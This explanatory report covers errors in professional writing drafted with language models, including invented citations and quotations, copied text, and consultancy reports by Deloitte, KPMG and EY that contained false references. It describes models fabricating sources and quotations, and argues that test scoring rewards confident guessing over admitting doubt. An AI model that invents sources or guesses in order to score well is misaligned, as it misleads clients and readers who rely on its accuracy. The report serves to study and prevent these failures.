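# Errors in professional writing outsourced to language models

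## What is being outsourced and what can go wrong

In January 2026 *The New York Times* ran the freelance critic Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*. In March a reader pointed out that the review resembled an earlier one in *The Guardian*, and Preston admitted that an AI tool had put the *Guardian* material into the draft. The *Times* stopped working with him, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026).

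Outsourced writing is text that one party produces for another to use, such as a consultant's report, a court filing, a magazine article, advertising copy or a reply to a customer. Companies have long bought this work from agencies and freelancers, but much of the drafting is now done by language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece. This report covers the errors that reach clients and readers this way. It does not count the use of a model as an error in itself. For example, in August 2026 the *Financial Times* put a notice on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed his draft, which the paper's code forbids, but the notice reported no mistake in the text.

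In August 2026, 32% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's random-sample surveys (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Daily use was 16% overall and 24% in professional services, which usually include law, accounting and consulting. Writing is the most common use. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) gives Gallup's results for the second quarter, when 52% of employees used AI in their jobs and 51% of those users wrote or edited with it, which is a little over a quarter of all employees. Nearly as many use it for search or research, which is where false sources tend to come in.

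The share of firms is higher among consultants. The Management Consultancies Association, the British trade body whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, told the business magazine Raconteur that around two thirds of its member firms use AI to generate written content. This figure does not show how many of their documents involved AI.

### The chain of hands

Suppose a health ministry commissions a report on hospital staffing from a consulting firm. The ministry is the client, and the finished report is the deliverable. The firm gives the drafting to an employee or a freelancer, who types a request and some notes into a language model. A partner or an editor reviews the draft. Then it goes out to readers, some of whom will quote it in their own reports.

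Everyone in this chain relies on a check that somebody else should have made. The ministry is paying for expertise and assumes that the firm has applied it, so its officials rarely open the footnotes. The firm assumes that its employee wrote the draft, or at least knows which parts a machine wrote. The employee sees properly formatted references and assumes that the tool got them from somewhere. The tool checks nothing unless someone has built a check into it. The reviewer assumes that the writer has read the sources, and so reads for argument, tone and house style. Readers see a well-known name on the cover and assume that everyone involved did their part.

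Firms may not know how much their employees use AI. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using AI, while 55% of working people said they used it for work or education. Its statisticians suggest that employees may be using the tools independently. Part of the gap arises because the second figure includes a good deal of educational use unrelated to an employer, and the same bulletin cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that puts use among British workers at about 36%. Better evidence that firms do not know is that larger businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI, or what share of their staff did.

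Freelancers may never receive the firm's rules. In March 2026, the Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles after the contributor confirmed that she had used ChatGPT on them. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, records that Crikey's editor admitted the site had not sent her its guidelines before she submitted the work.

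### How the tools write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

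P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here t₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula has no term for truth. True statements get a higher probability only to the extent that they were more likely in the training text. After the words "as the court held in", the name of a case is very likely, and a well-formed name that belongs to no case can be more likely than an admission that no case fits. Developers could train models to admit doubt more often, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training and testing reward a guess over "I don't know".

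A chatbot without retrieval answers from what it learned in training. With retrieval, software fetches documents or web pages and places them in the model's input before it writes, so a chatbot asked about a 2026 court ruling can have the ruling in its input. The model still writes by predicting one token at a time, so it can misstate the ruling or attribute a correct statement to the wrong page. Retrieval also adds a new way for other people's text to end up in the draft, because the model can copy it from the input.

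In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish research agents from chatbots with search by the number of steps they take. A chatbot handles a question with a single query, whereas a research agent searches, reads and combines sources over several rounds and returns a long report with citations. The two research agents in their test gave 41 and 113 web addresses per question, while the chatbots gave between 3 and 24.

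The research agents cited more web addresses than the chatbots but invented a larger share of them, 10.7% against 4.8%. Rao and colleagues counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy from any date. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three quarters of the research agents' total, which raised their average. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the difference between the two agents' designs matters more than the exact rates, which are a poor guide to current products.

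Errors can also enter as work passes between the models inside a research agent. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three leading open-source systems in which one model condenses web pages, another turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They sampled sentences from every stage on 20 research questions and checked each sentence only against what that stage had received. Where a model condensed one document at a time, it made mistakes in under 7% of sentences in two of the systems and in 15% in the third, which ran on a much smaller model. At the note-writing stage, the rate was between 47% and 71%.

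Those figures need some care because they count a true sentence with a dropped citation as a mistake, and because a language model did the marking. It agreed with human judges on 76% of a 50-sentence sample. The study does establish that mistakes start when a model has to combine several sources, as clients usually want in a report. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a report can score well for quality while individual citations in it remain impossible to verify.

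### Hallucination, plagiarism and infringement

A hallucination is model output that is fluent and plausible but false or without a source. In references, hallucinations take different forms. An invented citation refers to a work that does not exist, or combines parts of different real works. A garbled citation refers to a real work but gets the title, author or date wrong. An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for. A quick online search can expose an invented citation, but finding an unsupported one requires reading the source.

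Plagiarism is presenting another person's words or work as one's own. It breaches professional norms whether or not it breaks the law. Copyright infringement is the unlawful copying of protected expression, and crediting the source does not by itself make the copying legal.

Plagiarism and copyright infringement can occur separately. For example, a hotel chain might commission a brochure about Lisbon, and the writer's tool might fill a page with paragraphs from an 1870 guidebook. If the writer hands them in as her own, she has plagiarised but has not infringed copyright, which expired long ago. If the paragraphs instead come from last year's bestselling guidebook, and she prints the author's name and the title under them without asking the publisher, she has not plagiarised. She may well have infringed copyright, depending on how much she took and what exceptions the local law allows.

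Real cases are less clear, and editors do not need to settle the legal question before acting. In their note on the Preston review, the *Times* editors cited a violation of the paper's standards and did not mention copyright (reproduced on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

### Five kinds of failure

The documented failures sort into five kinds, mainly because each needs a different check.

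1. Invented sources and quotations. The draft cites works that do not exist or puts words into someone's mouth. The *Times* printed as a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre what was in fact an AI tool's summary of his views.
2. Copied text. The draft contains another writer's wording, which the model either stored in training (memorisation) or took from a page it had just retrieved. It often arrives as a near-copy, with the structure, facts and much of the wording intact after light rewriting. The Preston review belongs here.
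3. False accusations. An editor or client charges an honest writer with copying or with using a machine. To invent a typical case: a company refuses to pay a freelancer because an AI detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it, gave a high score to an essay she wrote herself. Such a wrong flag on sound work is a false positive.
4. Unfit copy. The text may be true and original, and still nobody should have published it. Bristol Live, a British local news brand, put out a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines.
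5. Tools that publish unread. The output goes straight to the public with no person in between. New York City ran a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, a case that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites.

A draft can fail in several of these ways at once, and a check for one kind of error can miss the others. For example, searching for every title in a bibliography will catch an invented book but not a paragraph copied from a real source.

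### Why the known cases give no error rate

Nearly everything publicly known about these failures comes from cases that somebody noticed, often by luck. The Preston review stood for more than two months until a reader of both papers wrote in. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column by a made-up author in April 2026, and its opinion editor grew suspicious only when the invoice had a different name on it. Tobitt notes that the magazine *Wired* caught another fake freelancer the same way.

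A list of such cases can't show how often these errors occur, because nobody counts the AI-drafted articles and reports that were fine, or the bad ones that nobody has caught. The list also overrepresents errors that are easy to spot. Anyone who reads a Facebook post can see a chatbot's leftover remark, but almost nobody will notice an unsupported citation on page 60 of a consultant's report. Newspapers publish what they commission, whereas many consultants' reports are never made public. Famous names also attract checkers. GPTZero, the company that found 16 nonexistent sources among the 27 citations in an EY Canada report, sells AI detection and has an obvious interest in catching a well-known firm. EY withdrew the report and said that it was not client work.

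A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations that could not be verified in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland. This 28% comes from one person's blog, so it is not a general error rate.

A usable error rate requires checking a whole body of work, or a random sample of it, rather than only the documents that already look suspicious. Raconteur reports that a study in *The Lancet* did something like this for biomedical papers and found fabricated references in about 57 of every 10,000 by early 2026, a twelvefold rise since 2023. That figure covers only one kind of error, in a field where authors expect peers to read their references, so it cannot be used as the rate for consultants' reports or advertising copy.

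## How invented sources and quotations get into a draft

An invented reference usually starts with an ordinary request, such as a marketing analyst asking for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, put that request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. No such article exists, although the journal is real, some of the surnames belong to real researchers, and the title opens like that of a real paper.

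### How a model fills in a reference

When a user asks a language model for papers, the most likely continuation is a list of papers rather than a statement that it can't recall any. References have a very regular format in the training text (surnames, initials, a year in brackets, a title, a journal, then numbers), so a model rarely gets the format wrong. It gets the content wrong more often, because a particular reference may have appeared in the training text only a few times or never.

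A language model fills in each part of a reference with something likely. It might start with surnames common in marketing research, then add a year when the topic was popular, a title that resembles others in the field, and a journal that prints such titles. Each choice fits the ones before it, so the reference looks convincing. Without search, the model doesn't check the finished reference against a library catalogue.

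Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct. Another 68 cited a real paper with at least one wrong detail, such as a co-author, the journal or the year, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi had told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but had also told it not to give any explanation. Niimi thinks the second instruction encouraged it to fill every field.

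The title and first author, which people mention in blogs and articles as well as in reference lists, came out right more often as a paper's citation count rose. Co-authors and journals were mostly wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to how well known the paper was, and Niimi suspects that the model picks a year from the period when the topic was active instead of recalling the paper's own.

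The model tended to reproduce references to papers with more than about 1,200 citations nearly word for word, but it could still make mistakes when citing famous papers. One reference credited the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors with an article whose title matches neither of their two famous papers on the subject. The model had apparently combined those two papers with several surveys that have similar names.

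A hundred references from one model can't establish a general error rate, but the pattern is worrying for professional writing. A consultant's report on hospital rosters or a lawyer's brief on a boundary dispute needs specialised sources that few people cite, the kind a model is most likely to get wrong.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Chatbots only occasionally reply that they know of no suitable paper. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers build and test models.

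The problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The model can learn spelling because it follows rules, but birthdays are arbitrary, so it can get one right only if the date appeared in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. The model will still write a date for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, because its training text is full of sentences that state dates.

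This account doesn't explain invented references well, since authors, publishers and libraries repeat real references all over the web. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that by this logic invented references should be rare. They suggest another cause, that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Niimi's muddled Goodfellow reference is consistent with this.

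After pretraining, developers train the model further and choose between versions partly by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

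Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests of language models in 2025. Nine gave no credit for admitting doubt, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The researchers cite results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer many questions and made far fewer errors.

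Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. On average, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should say that it does not know.

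Telling the leading models of late 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer was not enough to make them cautious. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions along with the scoring rule. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

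In one simple check, the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two versions disagree. On the ordinary version of the test, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would therefore put the safer version lower.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they first made this argument, and a developer has reason to favor an account that puts some of the blame on public leaderboards. The arithmetic holds regardless, but their experiment does not show how much invention would disappear under different scoring, because it changed the wording of the questions and not the models' training.

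*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this argument, contending that rewards for guessing cannot be the cause because a model can only generate text and so never chooses between answering and declining to answer. But "I don't know" is also generated text, and training can make it more or less likely. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which come from the same company, decline questions at very different rates.

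*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews competing explanations of hallucination, including a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a fixed store and otherwise says "I don't know". The reply matters more than the proof to someone buying a report, because a draft can always have a gap in place of an invented source.

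The same review also attributes the problem to human feedback. The people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them, so a consultant who asks for evidence that a policy works may be more likely to get some, real or invented.

Often no available source supports what a writer wants to say. Demir (2026) tested a version of this in *Commit or Abstain?*, using passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. Models had to pick the earlier court's decision from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of those items. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was wrong in 67% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%.

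Demir tested inexpensive models without search and at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. But models may do worse when a user asks for five supporting sources, because that request doesn't offer a way to decline, whereas every item in the test did.

### Why web search does not end the problem

Retrieval reduces hallucination by giving a model real sources to work from. The Danish newspaper Politiken has a tool that builds fact boxes from its own archive, but in May 2025 someone used a general AI tool instead, and the paper printed false claims about an author's prizes and books, according to Tobitt.

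When a model can search, the pages it cites are usually real, and the errors are instead in how the draft uses them. Suppose a consultant working on a hospital staffing report asks for a source showing that flexible rosters reduce nurse turnover. The search returns a news item from a nurses' association about a survey at one hospital. The model may garble the citation by giving a paraphrase of the headline as the title. If the text it receives has no byline, it may also list the association as the author, because that is the most prominent name on the page.

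A draft can also change what a source claims. In the survey, nurses on flexible rosters were more likely to say they planned to stay. The draft follows the request and says that flexible rosters reduce turnover, so this citation is also unsupported. A reviewer who clicks the link may miss the error because the page is real and on the right subject.

For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system on retrieved research papers and asked scientists to judge its answers about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, they identified 20 patterns of error, including fabricated citations, misattributed citations and failures to combine several papers correctly. Ten more scientists then tried the list, and it appeared to help them notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked.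 The study does not report how often the errors occur, but its judges knew the sources better than almost any client would.

The scoring problem remains when a model uses retrieval. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search sometimes fails to produce a confident answer, and a test that gives no credit for a blank answer still rewards guessing then. Research agents also make the note-writing mistakes that Hirsch and colleagues found.

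Invented references are also beginning to appear in search results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist there only because other papers cite them. A research agent, or even a careful writer, may therefore search for a doubtful title, find a listing, and take it as proof that the source exists.

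### How a summary becomes a quotation

Readers take quotation marks to mean that someone used exactly those words, but nothing in the way a language model writes ensures that the text between them matches a source. News stories usually give a politician's opinion as a quotation, so a model summarising that opinion for a news story may well put its summary in quotation marks.

*The New York Times* printed an invented quotation in a story about the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre. In the quotation, which the paper dated to a speech in March, Poilievre called members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and said that they should "resign their seats tonight" and stand in a by-election the next day. Poilievre had not referred to turncoats. In a speech in April, he had said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, so the quotation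 misrepresented his position as well as his words. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May 2026, more than two weeks after publication, and said in a note that the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned.

A reporter can also lose track of which words are the source's. In March 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica fired its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, over quotations it had attributed to the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. According to Edwards, whose account Tobitt reproduces, he was unwell and was adding material from Shambaugh's blog to a draft. He tried an experimental tool for extracting exact passages, but its content rules blocked the post because it described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, put it in his notes as quotations, and did not check the notes against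 the blog.

Peter Vandermeersch's blog had unverifiable quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. He routinely had ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini summarize reports, trusted the summaries, and wrote from them. He later said he should have presented the quoted words as paraphrases. He had noticed invented quotations in two of the posts late in 2025 and left them uncorrected.

In May 2026 a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool that was meant to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article, but the input did not include the article. The tool invented experts and quotations. Berlingske suspended the journalist, removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations. The error has the same cause as an invented reference. The task required named people saying particular things, and the model supplied likely names and words.

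These accounts come from editors' notes and from the journalists themselves, who had good reason to describe the errors as accidents rather than the result of cutting corners. Even so, all four writers could have prevented the error by looking for the exact words in the original speech, post or article.

### How often models invent citations

The early figures are out of date. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, as Niimi recounts. Zhao and colleagues report rates from 19.9% to 91.4% across experiments from 2023 to 2025. Differences in subject and prompt explain some of that spread, so the range is of little use for judging any one product.

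For a fairer comparison, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 case citations against two legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no case, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another. They modelled the requests on filings in which courts had already found false citations, so the requests may be harder than average.

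| Measured by | References checked | Model or date | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Case citations in drafted legal documents | GPT-3.5 (history) | about 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 92 requests | GPT-4o, mid-2024 (history) | 1.23% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 92 requests | GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |
| Niimi | 100 computer science references, no search | GPT-4.1, 2025 | 17% |
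| Rao and colleagues | Web addresses from chatbots with search | Models of 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | Web addresses from research agents | Models of 2024 and 2025 | 10.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | References in research papers | August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% |

The rows measure different things, and only those from Liu and colleagues form a series. In that series, the rate of false citations falls steeply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then rises again. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Obscure cases do not explain the rise, since the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest rates. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so the number of false citations a lawyer must find has grown faster than the rate. The count leaves out unsupported citations.

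Zhao and colleagues measured how many invented references get past human authors. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and searched for each title in scholarly databases, then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or an obscure publisher, so the researchers used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. The method cannot identify individual false references, but it avoids counting real works as invented just because the databases lack them.

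By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. It was 0.21% for biology preprints and 0.27% in a sample of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. If the trend continued to December, the four archives would have taken in about 147,000 invented references during 2025. That is probably an undercount, because Zhao and colleagues tolerated misspellings and did not count real works cited for claims they don't support.

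Most affected papers had a few false references among many sound ones. Rates were higher for authors working alone or in small teams, and much outsourced writing is done this way. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government reports, legal filings and journalism, where no comparable index of sources exists, but they did not measure it there.

Invented references in published papers began rising faster in mid-2024, just as Liu and colleagues recorded their lowest error rate for a model. More authors were using the tools, and a lower error rate across many more drafts can still produce more errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the faster rise reflects the spread of AI search and research assistants, which supply citations directly. Their only evidence for this is the timing, though they also found more invented references in fields where more authors appeared to write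 with AI.

Whether rates are falling therefore depends on the starting point. Models invent far fewer citations than they did in 2023, but the ChatGPT series did not improve steadily after mid-2024, and the share of invented references in research papers was still rising in August 2025. Demir's test is the closest measurement for the models of late 2026, but it counts wrong choices from a list, not invented cases. None of these studies compares the same current model with search on and off, so a firm cannot use them to estimate how many false references it would avoid by paying for a tool that searches.

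## Consultants' reports with false references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who break the conditions of their payments. The contract was worth A$440,000 (about US$290,000). Officials wanted independent advice on whether the system complied with the law and departmental policy. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report, which had 141 footnotes, on 4 July 2025.

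### How the Australian errors came to light

Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released with other emails. Links in 11 footnotes did not work. Eight had a stray space in the address, and three led to missing pages for real sources. The false references that caused the trouble had no links, so checking links could not have exposed them.

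Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the false references because he knew the field. Deloitte's report cited a book called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* six times, with page numbers each time, and attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Crawford's real book from the cited publisher is *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Rudge had never heard of the book Deloitte cited, and told the Associated Press that it was either "hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

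Rudge went to the *Australian Financial Review*, whose reporter wrote to the department on 22 August. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the reporter asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about the government's automated debt scheme. The report quoted a federal judge in the case as saying that officials must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. It cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but the orders have no such paragraphs and don't contain the quoted words. The report also misspelled the judge's name and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

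This error was more serious than a wrong title because Deloitte was reviewing an automated system that cuts people's payments, and the invented sentences set out a legal standard that such a system would have to meet.

The department then checked every footnote and marked 46 entries for review. Some problems were trivial, such as a policy document that had since been updated, but for others, the checker wrote that the work did not exist. The manual check caught a wrong report number for the Commonwealth Ombudsman in three footnotes but missed the same mistake in two more.

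Shmatko, Esau and Cui (2025) later ran the report through a citation checker sold by their company, GPTZero. *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution* lists 20 footnotes as probably invented, all of which the department had marked. The 20 footnotes cite 13 different works. One is a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that combines those of the judge Melissa Perry and the academic Natalie Cujes. Another is a garbled citation, which the department traced to an accounting article with a similar title and authors.

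### What Deloitte used AI for

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, released under freedom of information law in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). After finishing the review, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, to prepare it for publication. They asked the chatbots to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and gave them a list of sources and some draft footnotes to complete in the right style. Staff checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

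This account fits the way models fill in references, but it is unclear whether the team gave the tool the complete source list, as Deloitte said. If it did, the model must have altered real entries. Otherwise, somebody drafted footnotes without having the sources at hand, which would be a worse failing than careless formatting.

With the department's consent, Deloitte's team had also used a set of programs built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on the department's own cloud account, to help analyse the system's code. Deloitte's corrected report, issued on 26 September, disclosed this tool in its methodology but did not disclose the chatbots that had caused the errors in the footnotes. *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, an Ars Technica article, found the disclosure on page 58 of the 273-page new version and treated the tool as the explanation for the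 false references, although by Deloitte's account to the finance department, the tool did not cause them.

In letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) also released, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had apologised for the citations without telling the department, its client, that AI had caused the errors. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, because of the quality of the report and the firm's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment. In an apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

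The corrected report's reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. Karp (2025) reports in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the corrected report contained new citation errors, and that two academics whose work it now cited doubted that the work had much to do with welfare compliance.

Deloitte's first list of corrections, sent on 22 August, gives some support to their suspicion that the firm had merely found real works to replace the false references. It replaced all six citations of the non-existent Crawford book with a single chapter that Crawford had co-written. It also replaced an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, about lessons from the social security system, with a real one by Adams about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page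 for the report, records another round of corrections on 3 February 2026.

### The Newfoundland health plan

A second Deloitte report for a government was found to contain similar errors that November. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to research papers that did not exist or that the local news site could not find.

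The plan cited one of these papers for the claim that retention bonuses save money because recruiting and training new staff costs more. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as an author in the citation, told the Independent that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author on another, said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. The plan cited a third paper to show that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload, but the society that owns the journal named in the citation confirmed that it had never published the article.

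Deloitte Canada told the site that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of research citations, and that it stood by its recommendations (The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction because it oversees the accounting firm Deloitte LLP, and the province had contracted with the consulting company Deloitte Inc. (Ricochet and The Independent's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*).

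### KPMG's "Total Experience"

Governments commissioned and paid for both Deloitte reports. Most of the other known cases are marketing reports, which consulting firms publish under their own names to display their expertise and attract business. No client paid for these, so there is nobody to refund, but anyone can download and check them.

KPMG International published such a report, *Total Experience*, in October 2025. It presents the firm's annual study of customer experience, with an emphasis on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The second part of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series on consulting firms, checks the report's 45 citations. Five were accurate, 28 were garbled and 12 were too vague to identify. One of the vague citations consists of "Slovak Lines", a description of travel services and a year.

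GPTZero was lenient with the five citations, since its own notes list a wrong year or author for three of them. It was stricter with the 28. It labels 16 of them hallucinations but gives a probable real source for each, so none of the 16 appears to be invented.

Readers can usually work around a garbled title, so it matters more whether the source supports the claim. GPTZero's reviewer judged this separately for the 33 citations with an identifiable source. The totals below compare those judgements with the accuracy of each reference.

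| Reference | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it | Not judged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Garbled | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Unidentifiable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 45 |

Only 12 of the 33 sources fully supported the claim. The accurate references did no better than the garbled ones, although there were only five accurate ones, too few to conclude much. Someone who checked only that each source existed would have missed that two of the accurate references cited sources that did not support the text.

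A few of the labels are harsh. One source gets "partial support" because GPTZero thinks a human researcher would not have picked such a poor website, a reason unrelated to what the website said. Another fails because its footnote seems to be two paragraphs too late. Moving both to the first column would bring its total to 14 of 33.

In 11 of the 14 failures, GPTZero's objection is that the source contains nothing about AI agents. One of these sources, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, describes human agents. Careless copying would produce some errors that didn't favour the report's theme, but nearly all of these errors favour it. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agentic AI and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. Nobody from KPMG has confirmed this, but it fits what happens when a request gives a model no easy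 way to return no results.

According to a case study in KPMG's report, Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, uses AI agents for real-time analytics that manage household energy, including smart appliances and electric cars. The closest match for the citation is a July 2025 press release announcing that Verbund's venture capital arm had invested in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing an AI platform to optimise energy use for commercial and industrial customers. The case study thus presents an investment in a company as use of its product, and a product for industry as one for homes. The press release does not contain the phrase "AI agents" or mention appliances or electric vehicles.

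According to another case study, the East Japan Railway Company uses AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The cited source is a 2019 press release about the railway joining the MaaS Alliance, a transport industry body. The press release doesn't mention AI, and nobody was selling AI agents of this kind in 2019. A reviewer who noticed the date in the endnote could have caught the error without opening the source.

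Passages without footnotes also contained errors. KPMG's report describes the airline Emirates' Sara as a mobile chatbot that can change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot that Emirates introduced in 2023, and it cannot change bookings.

### EY, PwC and Accenture

GPTZero's series began with *Points of Attack*, a 44-page marketing report on fraud in loyalty schemes that EY Canada published in late 2025 under the names of two partners and a senior manager. EY withdrew it after GPTZero found that 16 of its 27 citations led to nonexistent sources.

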